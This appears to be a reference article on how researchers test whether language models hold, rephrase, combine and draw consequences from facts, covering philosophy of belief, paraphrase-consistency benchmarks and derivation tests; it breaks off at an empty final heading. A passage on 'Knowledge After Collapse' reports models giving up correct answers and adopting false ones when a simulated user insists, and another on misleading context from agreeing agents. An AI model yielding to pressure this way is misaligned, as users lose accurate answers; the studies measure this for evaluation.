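# Testing explicit and implicit knowledge in language models

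## What it takes to hold a claim rather than repeat it

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous collections of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Once trained, it can answer questions about geography, medicine or law. A correct answer shows that the model can produce a claim, but not whether it can put the claim in other words, connect it to other facts, or act on it when nobody mentions it. Computer scientists have built several kinds of tests for these further abilities. Philosophers had already argued for decades about what separates believing something from being able to say it.

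Suppose a model has learned two invented facts in exactly this wording: "Teresa Obrecht directs the Karsay Observatory" and "The Karsay Observatory is in the town of Marnholt." It has learned nothing else about Obrecht, the observatory or the town.

| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which observatory does Teresa Obrecht direct? | Karsay |
| Paraphrase | Teresa Obrecht is in charge of an observatory. What is its name? | Karsay |
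| Denial | True or false: Teresa Obrecht does not direct the Karsay Observatory. | False |
| Reversal | Who directs the Karsay Observatory? | Teresa Obrecht |
| Combination | In which town is the observatory that Teresa Obrecht directs? | Marnholt |
| Consequence | Marnholt has shut every observatory in the town. Is Teresa Obrecht's still open? | No |

A model can answer the direct question by matching words, because the question repeats most of the sentence and leaves a gap where the answer goes. Word matching is not enough for the questions further down the table. The reversal question starts from the observatory, whereas the sentence started from the woman. The combination question does not contain the word "Karsay", so the model has to supply it. The consequence question does not ask for a name.

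*Acceptance* here means that a model states a claim or affirms it when asked directly. *Use* means that it answers or acts correctly on a task that depends on the claim but doesn't mention it. The paraphrase, denial and reversal tests measure how well acceptance holds when the claim's form changes, while the combination and consequence tests measure use. A *dissociation* occurs when a model accepts a claim without using it, or uses it without accepting it. The same gap can occur with concepts, as when a model defines a term correctly but misapplies it.

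A model may answer the last row incorrectly because it never learned where the observatory is, because it has both facts but fails to combine them, or because it misinterprets the word "shut". A careful experimenter therefore checks that the model accepts each fact separately before counting a failure to combine them as a failure to use what it knows.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

Logicians and psychologists both speak of implicit belief, and they mean different things by it.

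The logical meaning grew out of a problem with the standard formal model of belief, which began with Jaakko Hintikka. In that model, a person's beliefs leave open a set of possible worlds, and the person believes *p* when *p* is true in all of them. If *p* implies *q*, then *q* is true in all of those worlds too, so the person also believes *q*. The model therefore has people believing every consequence of their beliefs and every truth of logic. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, offered an alternative that avoids this result and is easier to compute with. He used two operators, where B*p* means that an agent explicitly believes *p*, and L*p* means that *p* follows from what the agent explicitly believes. B*p* implies L*p*, but not the reverse.

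To get this result he replaced complete and consistent worlds with *situations*, which may support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, both or neither. A situation that supports both *p* and not-*p* also supports "not-*p* or *q*", which is how logicians read "if *p* then *q*", even if it doesn't support *q*. An agent can therefore explicitly believe both *p* and "if *p* then *q*" without explicitly believing *q*. In the observatory example, the two sentences are explicit and "Obrecht directs an observatory in Marnholt" is implicit. In this reference, an *entailed claim* is anything that follows in this way from claims a model accepts, whether or not the model has ever stated it.

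Psychologists use the word "implicit" for information that guides people who cannot report it. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) gives some clear examples. Native speakers consistently sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones but cannot say how they do it. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men compared two photographs of a girl that were nearly identical, except that Hess had enlarged her pupils in one. They regularly found the retouched photograph more attractive but could not say why, and generally could not point to any difference. The corresponding term for models is *unstated knowledge*, which is information that shapes a model's behaviour or internal states but that the model does not report. For instance, a model might recommend restaurants in Marnholt to Obrecht's visitors but, when asked where Obrecht works, reply that it has no idea.

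The two meanings call for opposite experiments. An experimenter testing for an entailed claim starts with what the model says and looks for the consequences, while one testing for unstated knowledge starts with what the model does and checks whether the model can also state that knowledge.

Nobody believes every consequence of what they believe. "Obrecht directs the Karsay Observatory" entails "Obrecht directs the Karsay Observatory or it is raining", and one can keep adding alternatives forever, so no finite memory could hold the list. The more interesting consequences are often too hard to derive. The axioms of arithmetic entail theorems that took mathematicians centuries to find, and a schoolchild who accepts the axioms does not thereby believe the theorems. Stich adds that some inferences may be logically permissible but psychologically impossible for humans.

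Failing to draw a consequence is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't hold a claim until we know how far away the consequence was. If someone accepts both observatory facts but cannot name the town where Obrecht's observatory stands, they have missed a single short step, and it is hard to say in what sense they accepted the facts. Missing a conclusion twenty steps away shows only that reasoning has limits. These failures differ in degree, depending on the number of steps, how many other facts each step needs, and whether the thinker had time or paper.

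### Facts in the weights, facts in the prompt

A language model has fairly exact counterparts to paper and memory. A user can write a fact into the *prompt*, the text that the model receives with the question, much as one would write it on paper. The model can also learn a fact through training, which leaves traces of it in the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that ordinarily stay fixed while the model answers. The source of the facts changes what a test measures. The combination question is a reading exercise if both observatory sentences are in the prompt, but if the model learned both only through training, it has to recall one fact in order to look up the other.

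Experimenters who want to know exactly what text a model was trained on often use *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. Facts about people like Obrecht are convenient here because no earlier training text can have mentioned them.

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of temporary numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off these activations, such as whether the input sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. To learn whether the model relies on it, the researcher has to change the activations or the weights and see whether the model's answers change too.

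Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. With such a *chain of thought*, a model can write "Obrecht directs Karsay" and then use that text to continue with "Karsay is in Marnholt". Without one, the model has to combine the two facts inside the network. A score on a combination test means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenter allowed a chain of thought.

### What philosophers ask of a belief

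Stich asked why the states behind a speaker's feel for grammar do not seem to be beliefs, although they store information and help cause beliefs. He called such states *subdoxastic* and identified two features of beliefs that they lack. The first is access, since ordinary people can generally say what they believe when asked. The second is what he called inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief, combined with suitable others, can help lead to almost any other.

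His example is a grammatical rule, *r*. Suppose a speaker's language system stores *r*, and the speaker comes to believe that if *r* holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The speaker does not infer that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule does not combine with the new belief. A linguist who believes *r*, even wrongly, and comes to hold the same new belief will probably draw that conclusion. Both have the same information, but only the linguist can use it freely in further reasoning.

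Access and integration correspond closely to acceptance and use. In normal adults they tend to occur together, and Stich's examples are states that people use narrowly and do not report. A language model might do the reverse, affirming a sentence whenever asked without using it for anything else.

Stich also had to answer Gilbert Harman, who argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that the perceiver believes whatever serves as data for inference. Stich was willing to grant the inference, but he denied that only beliefs can take part in it and held that the old boundary between beliefs and other states still marked a real psychological difference. The same dispute arises for networks, because any activation that affects the output is, in some sense, information that the model uses. It would be hard to avoid calling all of that information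 belief on Harman's approach, whereas Stich's approach looks at the range of things that the information can affect.

Acceptance and use sometimes conflict in people too. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses a person who sincerely asserts that all races are intellectually equal but behaves as if his own were superior. He considers this an in-between case of believing, where neither ascribing nor denying the belief is quite right. If he is right, then when a model shows a similar dissociation, there may be no further fact about what it "really" believes beyond its pattern of successes and failures.

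Under Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a conception of. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, trace this to a passage Evans published in 1982. Elsewhere he applied the same idea to the subject of the thought, so the person must also be able to think that *b* is *F* and that *c* is *F*. For example, someone who can think that Obrecht directs the Karsay observatory, and who has the idea of another person and another observatory, can also think that the other person directs Karsay and that Obrecht directs the other observatory. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense (the usual example is "Caesar is prime"). He also conceded that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

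How strong the constraint is depends on choices Evans left open. Clapp and Duhau sort them into three: what counts as being *able* to have a thought, what counts as *having* it, and how many of the possible recombinations the thinker must manage. Strict readings of all three make it implausible that even human beings comply, while lax readings make compliance mean next to nothing. *The Generality of Particular Thought* likewise argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. Anyone designing a recombination test for a model faces the same choices, usually when deciding how many new combinations to try and what score to accept.

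Evans's constraint is also an imperfect fit here because it concerns which thoughts a thinker can entertain, whether true or false. A language model can write "Obrecht directs the Paris Observatory" as fluently as the sentence it learned, so in the text it produces, it can recombine almost without limit. The combination row in the table also requires the model to arrive at the recombination that is true.

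#### Tacit knowledge and its causes

Stich and Evans describe what a thinker can do. Martin Davies, writing in 1990 about the neural networks of the time, added a condition on what happens inside the thinker. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this condition to current models.

Davies was looking for something between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. In Davies's sense, a system knows a rule explicitly if it stores the rule as a separate item and retrieves it when needed, as the expert system Cyc does, whether or not it can state the rule. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to fit it, which is too easy to achieve. Budding points out that a network that tells cats from dogs may fit the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. W. V. Quine had raised this problem against Noam Chomsky,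 asking in what sense one set of rules guides speakers if many sets fit what they do.

*Tacit knowledge*, in Davies's sense, lies in the middle. No item in the system spells out the rule, but some structure in it causes the behaviour that the rule describes. Davies set three constraints:

- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do.
- *Causal systematicity.* Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common internal cause produces all of them.
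- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs in question share some physical property, and this property is what sends them to the common cause.

Two networks might each correctly answer ten differently worded questions about which observatory Obrecht directs. One has memorised ten separate pairs of question and answer, while the other uses a single internal structure for all ten questions. We can't distinguish them by their answers, but we can by intervening on their internals. Altering the shared structure changes all ten answers, whereas altering one memorised pair changes only one. This gives Davies's account a reply to Quine, which is that the rule guiding a system is the one that matches the causes of its answers.

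Davies thought that neural networks would fail. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with the context, so "coffee" has one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing guarantees that the same causal mechanism processes both, and the network lacks causal systematicity as well as syntactic structure.

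Budding answers that similar inputs don't need to share an identical mark. The first stage of a modern language model, its embedding layer, turns each word into a vector, and words of similar meaning receive vectors that lie close together. She argues that this closeness can direct similar inputs to the same mechanism as well as an identical mark could, and her case depends on this claim. Closeness is a matter of degree, so if causal systematicity depends on it, we should expect causal systematicity to be a matter of degree as well, with questions at the edge of a cluster sometimes failing to reach the shared mechanism.

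She relies on an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for evidence that the machinery is shared. They corrupted a model's activations until it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Then they restored the activations bit by bit until the right answer came back. Restorations in certain middle layers mattered most. They next rewrote a small part of the weights in such a layer so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The model gave the new location in answer to the original wording and, at a high rate, to paraphrases not included in the edit, while its answers about most unrelated facts did not change. When an edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model even wrote that a walker would pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

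Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary, and "preliminary" deserves at least as much weight as "compelling". Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some changed what the model said about unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits in other places succeeded about as well, so the tracing step may not show where a fact is stored. GPT-J, the model Budding discusses, is also an early one. Most of the measurements concern paraphrase. A common cause behind ten wordings of one fact would meet Davies's requirement, but it would tell us little about whether the model can combine that fact with another. A model could satisfy his constraints in the upper rows of the observatory table and fail in the bottom two.

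*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) combines several of these concerns into four standards, suited to work with probes, for deciding whether something inside a model represents the model's beliefs. *Accuracy* means that the representation generally marks true claims as true, at least on subjects the model had a fair chance to learn. *Coherence* means that the markings fit together, so that confidence in "Obrecht directs Karsay" and confidence in its denial add up to one. *Uniformity* means that the same representation works for different subjects, such as observatories, chemistry and football. *Use* means that the model's output depends on the representation.

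Each standard is easy to meet on its own. If most of the true sentences in a sample came from encyclopedias, a probe could score well on accuracy just by detecting whether a sentence sounds like an encyclopedia entry. The model might not use that signal at all. Researchers who plant false claims in models use a related measure, *belief depth*, which combines how widely the model applies a claim, how well the claim survives challenge and how the model represents it internally.

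### Whether models know anything

This leaves the everyday question of whether a model *knows* that Paris is the capital of France. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that can be checked in a model. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists, to rate each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "for" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "against" means 1 or 2.

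| To know a claim is to have | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| a true belief | 49% against | 52% for |
| a true belief with a justification | 47% for, 34% against | 57% for |
| a basic state that no one can analyse further | 84% against | 57% against |
| a true belief that comes from aiming at the truth | 62% for | 57% for |
| a belief that supports correct predictions | 60% against | 31% for, 36% against |

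The formal version of the true-belief definition is extremely strict, although the definition sounds lenient. Fierro and colleagues follow the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that no belief can be held in isolation. They require that the model be confident of *p*, that it believe every *q* that *p* implies, and that it believe nothing that implies not-*p*. No finite thinker could meet these conditions if they are read literally. The questionnaire left out the extra conditions for brevity, which may explain some of the philosophers' resistance. The prediction-based definition is similar but looser. It covers only relevant consequences, and the model need only probably believe them, with a suggested threshold of 0.95.

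Whether a model knows a claim can depend on the definition of knowledge. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses have fur, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not know that they are mammals under the strict definition. It does know this under the prediction-based definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. It also meets the justification-based definition, because when the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it described the monotremes, the mammals that lay eggs, and placed the platypus among them.

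The strict verdict seems harsh, because people also say "mammals do not lay eggs" and mean it as a rule with exceptions. Part of the contradiction comes from reading a loose generalisation as a universal law. Still, this is the kind of failure a consequence test is meant to catch, since the model had the exception available and did not use it to answer the general question.

The survey asked whether language models know anything at present. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes, a difference of one person in a group of about 38. When asked whether such models *could* know in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and research groups, and they answered no later than 2024, about weaker models than today's. The survey is better evidence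 that the two professions mean different things by "know" than of current expert opinion.

### Criteria made for minds

One may object that most of these standards describe human beings, and that applying them to a network assumes what needs proving. Stich's notion of access includes a characteristic conscious experience, and Evans was writing about thought. On a common view, knowing the capital of France requires the concepts of France and of a capital. Budding acknowledges that states of tacit knowledge may involve no such concepts, but she keeps the word "knowledge" and sets that dispute aside. In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, 44% of the computer scientists and 33% of the philosophers wanted a separate definition for non-humans, while 34% and 30%, respectively, wanted the same definition for all.

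Acceptance raises a more practical difficulty. Stich could say that a believer will assent when asked, provided that the person is normal, attentive and cooperative and has no motive to deceive. Everyone has a rough idea of what those conditions mean for a person. It is much less clear which circumstances are normal for a language model, which may change its answer from "yes" to "no" when the question is asked in a different tone.

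The best reply is to read the criteria purely as claims about behaviour and its causes. Access then means only that the model can report the claim. Inferential integration becomes a prediction about which other answers change when a model learns a claim, and Evans's constraint becomes a prediction about which recombinations the model can handle. Davies's account needs little change because it is already causal. None of these predictions depends on whether the model is conscious.

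This reading supports a statement such as "after learning both facts, the model named the right town in 60 of 100 cases without writing out any steps", but it does not by itself support "the model believes that Obrecht works in Marnholt". Under this reading, experimenters must also rule out mundane explanations such as memorisation. A network that had memorised the answers to all six observatory questions would pass every row of the table. Researchers guard against this by inventing the facts, keeping the test questions out of the training text, and, where they can, looking inside the network to see what produced the answer.

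## Asking the same question in different words

The simplest way to check for a memorised answer is to rephrase the question. If a model names Karsay when asked what Obrecht "directs" but another observatory when asked what she "is in charge of", its acceptance of the claim that Obrecht directs Karsay depends on the wording. *Paraphrase consistency* is how often a model gives the same answer to questions with the same meaning.

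### Building the test

The experimenter chooses a fact with one right answer, writes several versions of the question, checks that they mean the same thing, puts them to the model under fixed settings and counts the matching answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took unusual care in writing and checking the versions. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and discarded any rewrite that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since a near copy tests very little. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each rewrite asked for the same information, and a smaller model checked that the original and the rewrite entailed each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the meaning was the same in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

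Language models normally pick each next word partly by chance, so a model can give different answers even when the wording of a question stays the same. If a model answers "Karsay" 80% of the time and "Paris" 20% of the time, whatever the wording, two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. About a third of all pairs therefore disagree, even though the wording has no effect. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by switching the randomness off. The alternative is to ask every version many times and check whether answers differ more between wordings than within the same wording.

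With *n* versions of a question there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and pairwise consistency is the share of those pairs that match:

consistency = matching pairs ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Five versions of the Obrecht question make 10 pairs. If four answers are "Karsay" and the fifth is "Paris", 6 of the 10 pairs match, so consistency is 0.6. The one different answer lowers consistency by 0.4 because it disagrees with all four others.

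Consistency does not depend on whether the answers are correct. If the model had said "Paris" four times and "Karsay" once, consistency would still be 0.6, but accuracy over the five versions would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. A stricter score combines consistency and accuracy by counting a fact only when the model answers every version correctly, so it would be zero in both cases.

### ParaRel

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". Annotators accepted 95.5% of a sample as paraphrases. The models tested were BERT and related models, an earlier type of language model that fills a gap in a sentence. They chose from a fixed list of candidates, which made the task easier than open answering.

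| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

BERT-large placed the birth of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, in Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the pattern. Its consistency ranged from 92% for capital cities to 44% for ownership. The bottom row of the table shows results for a rule that ignores the subject and gives the most frequent answer for each relation. This rule is perfectly consistent but contains no information about any particular person or programme.

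Training a model only to give matching answers can make it more consistent but less accurate. Elazar and colleagues gave the smaller BERT-base extra training that rewarded matching answers alongside its ordinary gap-filling task. Its consistency on other relations rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, with a small gain in accuracy. When they left out the gap-filling task, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

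### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Current models are far more capable than BERT, and rewording a question barely changes their average scores. Across the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, accuracy typically shifted by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions were much less stable. The researchers scored Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, once on its answers to the original wording and once on its majority answers across wordings. The two grades differed on 23% of the questions, but overall accuracy was the same because the model lost as many right answers as it gained.

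Larger models were more consistent but still not stable. GPT-4.1 received different grades for the same question on 30% of SimpleQA (short, difficult factual questions), 21% of TruthfulQA and 15% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The grades for the factual benchmarks were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers counted as agreement, whereas ParaRel's pairwise score would have counted them as a mismatch. Among Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were more consistent, and consistency also rose when the models wrote a long chain of thought.

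Faghih and colleagues compare the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording with the share it answers correctly in all of them. The first share was sometimes 30 points above ordinary accuracy, which they interpret as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve. Lucky guesses also raise the first share, so the whole gap should not be counted as knowledge. Someone who tosses a coin for each of five versions of a yes-or-no question will get at least one right 97% of the time.

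They also tried to recover the missing knowledge by having each model paraphrase the question before answering. On SimpleQA, this increased the number of correct answers for six of the seven models. For GPT-3.5, however, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, which looks more like extra guessing than better recall. GPT-4.1 provides better, though slight, evidence of recovered knowledge, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong answers hardly changed.

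Some of the instability in earlier studies came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put benchmark questions into 12 templates that differed in their instructions and answer format. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were right. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation.

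Their own human grading supports a narrower conclusion, that better scoring removes the large swings in average accuracy but the grades on many individual questions still depend on the template. All 12 templates led to the same grade on 73% of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was only 52%. It was highest, at 88%, for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, but Faghih and colleagues found that this model answers only about 16% of SimpleQA correctly, so most of those matching grades were probably for wrong answers.

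### Searching for the wording that fails

Testing ordinary paraphrases shows how often a change of wording matters, but experimenters can also search for wordings that make a model fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases, rewarding it when a judge model accepted the meaning as unchanged but a question-answering model answered incorrectly. They then tested the paraphrases on other models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording.

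On TruthfulQA, one such paraphrase made GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, give a wrong answer to 6.2% of these questions. With five attempts per question, at least one succeeded for 14.6%. The figures for Qwen2.5-3B, the small model whose mistakes had guided the training, were 48.0% and 87.0%. GPT-5 did worse on SimpleQuestions, a set of plain factual questions, where one paraphrase changed 9.9% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and at least one of five did so for 26.0%.

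Ordinary users would see lower failure rates, because the search selects difficult paraphrases. The search can also exploit the judge's errors. If a rewrite changes the meaning of the question and the judge misses the change, it earns the same reward as one that exposes a weakness. Human annotators accepted 83% of the first paraphrases in a sample, while the judge accepted 87% across the whole set. Errors of that size could account for a good part of GPT-5's 6.2%, but little of the 48% with the small model.

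Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on such paraphrases with their right answers. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell slightly, from 38.3% to 35.4%. The result fits better with steadier access to facts the model already had, because training that mainly added facts should have raised both figures.

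### Changing names and format

A paraphrase usually keeps the name of the person or thing being asked about. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) changed only the name. They built 15,888 pairs of questions using alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The 13 models they tested handled changes in accents, punctuation and spelling well, and aliases and abbreviations less well. Pythia-12B, an open research model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave that of "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms, as actor.

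The model may fail because it has trouble recalling the fact from an unusual name, or because it never learned that Jack Back is Guetta. In the second case, the question is a combination test, since answering it requires two facts. Ignorance of the alias cannot explain cases where the model answers correctly only when given the alias. For example, Pythia-12B said the Spanish footballer José García Castro played baseball, and named the right sport only when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II.

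Changing the format is less likely to alter the question. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods that researchers use to decide whether a model knows an answer, including the probability the model assigns to its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and a probe on its activations. The tests added stray spaces and typing errors, reordered the options of multiple-choice questions, or put a worked example before the question.

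The main score runs from 0 to 1. It combines two overlaps, one between the questions a method marks as known before and after the change, and one between those it marks as unknown. For the model Mistral-7B, the probability method scored 0.74 after extra spaces were added and 0.40 after the options were reshuffled. Even after the reshuffling, the verdict stayed the same on 75% of questions. The second score was low because the method marked few questions as unknown, and those were mostly different ones each time. Disagreement between methods was more serious. Given the same model and questions, two methods reached the same verdict on as few as 7% of them, so a statement that a model "does not know" something means little without the name of the method.

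### Changing the surrounding text

Another test keeps the question the same and changes the text before it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) preceded each question with a sentence that was on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer. For example, before "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?", they wrote that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and defined *cross-contextual consistency* as 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

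Wu and colleagues propose measuring an answer's credibility by how stable it is when a sentence is added to the question, on the view that a stable answer is more likely to be right. To test the measure, they estimated how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On SimpleQA, averaged over 16 models, the result was 0.823, compared with 0.773 for agreement across paraphrases and 0.792 for agreement across repeated samples of the same question. On a set of secondary-school statistics questions, it was only 0.597. The measure's advantage is modest for ranking answers and larger when the score is treated as a probability of being correct. On SimpleQA, the average gap between score and actual accuracy was 0.166, compared with 0.411 for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to paraphrases that change the question's meaning, which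 adding a sentence avoids because the question stays intact.

Misleading text is a much harder test. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The 30 identical answers had shown only that the model was consistent when the context wasn't misleading.

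In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens after a model accepts a false answer under pressure. They used only questions that the model answered correctly in two wordings. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, did so for just 313 of 1,500 questions. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer until the model adopted it. In 46 such cases, the researchers asked Llama the question again in identical words but with different conversation histories. It answered correctly 16 times when the prompt contained the whole conversation, and 42 times when the prompt contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The right answer was still available, but the earlier conversation kept the model from giving it. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same experiment, the difference was not significant after statistical correction.

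Models adopted the false answer less often under twelve alternative phrasings of the pressure than under the standard one, by 13 to 29 points on average, depending on the model. A single figure for how easily a model adopts false answers under pressure therefore depends on wording, just as a single figure for its knowledge does.

A model should also change its answer when the context gives it good reason to. Dutta and colleagues discarded the conversation whenever the model reversed its answer, then asked the question again in two wordings. This cut persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none, but it also cut correct responses to genuine corrections from 163 in 200 to none.

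### Other languages and denials

Translating a statement removes nearly all the shared words, so it tests whether a model's acceptance of a claim depends on the phrasing of one language. Consistency can also be measured separately within each language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that two multilingual models from BERT's generation were about as consistent as BERT in English, but considerably less consistent in other languages. Models are usually trained on less text in those languages, and a translated pattern can be clumsy or ambiguous, so a low score may reflect the training data or the test as well as the model.

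Negating a statement changes the right answer. Elazar and colleagues point to earlier work in which models tended to complete "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" in the same way. A model that writes "fly" after any sentence about birds would pass every paraphrase test but fail this one. Negation also exposes a tendency to say yes, since a model with that tendency will affirm both that Obrecht directs Karsay and that she does not. Questions that reverse the direction of a fact raise separate difficulties, which depend on how the model learned the fact.

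### Reading a pass and a fail

When a model fails, the experimenter should first check the test for faults. A paraphrase may be ambiguous, the sampling may be random, or the scoring may be too rigid. Dutta and colleagues audited 690 of their questions by hand and kept 457. Their automatic grader also rejected the correct answer "Tyra Banks" because the model had put the name in a full sentence. Once such faults are excluded, a failure shows that the model's acceptance of the fact depends on the form of the question, and that a correct answer to one version overstated that acceptance. It does not show that the model lacks the fact, particularly if the model answers other wordings correctly.

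A pass shows that the model gives the same answer across the wordings tried. If the answer is also correct, the experimenter can say that the model accepts the claim across those wordings. A fixed bias can produce the same result, so it helps to ask about other directors too. A model that answers "Karsay" for all of them has learned nothing about Obrecht. Memorisation is harder to exclude for well-known facts, because the training text may contain the question in many wordings.

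Even more capable models can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats each time it answers the same question. As models grow, their inconsistent errors become much rarer, but repeated errors stay about as common or become more common. An experimenter who trusts consistent answers will therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's mistakes.

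A model that answers correctly in every wording may still have dissimilar activations across the wordings, and it may be unable to infer anything from the claim.

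## Asking for the consequences of accepted claims

A *derivation task* requires a model to give a consequence of a claim rather than the claim itself. The simplest kind needs one step of logic, from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*. If a model accepts that swallows are birds, and that swallows have wings if they are birds, it should also accept that swallows have wings.

### The closure rate and its control

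The experimenter asks about the three sentences in three separate conversations, so that the premises are not in the prompt when the model answers the last question. Logicians call a set of beliefs *closed* when it contains everything that follows from it. The *closure rate* is the share of cases in which a model that accepts both premises also accepts the conclusion:

closure rate = cases where it accepts *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and *q* ÷ cases where it accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*"

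A high rate proves little on its own, because the model has probably read many times that swallows have wings and can accept the conclusion without deriving it from anything. It may also just tend to say yes. The experimenter therefore needs matched cases in which the model accepts the conditional but rejects *p*. For example, a model may deny that bats are birds, agree that they would have wings if they were, and accept that they have wings anyway.

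Suppose the results look like this:

| Model's answers on the premises | Cases | Accepts *q* | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Rejects *p*, accepts "if *p* then *q*" | 400 | 280 | 70% |

The closure rate is 75%, but the model also accepts *q* in 70% of cases when it rejects *p*, so accepting *p* can account for only five points. With 400 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to +11 points, so there may be no real difference. An experimenter would need roughly 1,250 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. Even a real difference might not come from inference, because texts that say swallows are birds often mention their wings too. A stronger test is to teach the model *p* and then check whether its answers about *q* change, as researchers do when they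 plant false claims.

Failures are also ambiguous, because the model may lack both *p* and *q*, or hold one without the other. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) separates these cases by asking a cluster of linked yes-or-no questions whose right answer is always "yes". A model that answers "no" to all of them may lack the knowledge, whereas one that answers "no" to only one contradicts itself.

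Uncertainty creates a further problem. If a model gives *p* a probability of 0.9, and "if *p* then *q*" a probability of 0.9, it can coherently give *q* a probability as low as 0.8, because the two chances of error can add up. If the experimenter counts 0.9 as acceptance, a coherent model can therefore accept both premises but not the conclusion. With ten premises at 0.9 each, the probability of a conclusion that needs all ten can be as low as 0. It is therefore fair to expect closure only for short inferences from claims the model is nearly sure of.

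### Early measurements, and training for closure

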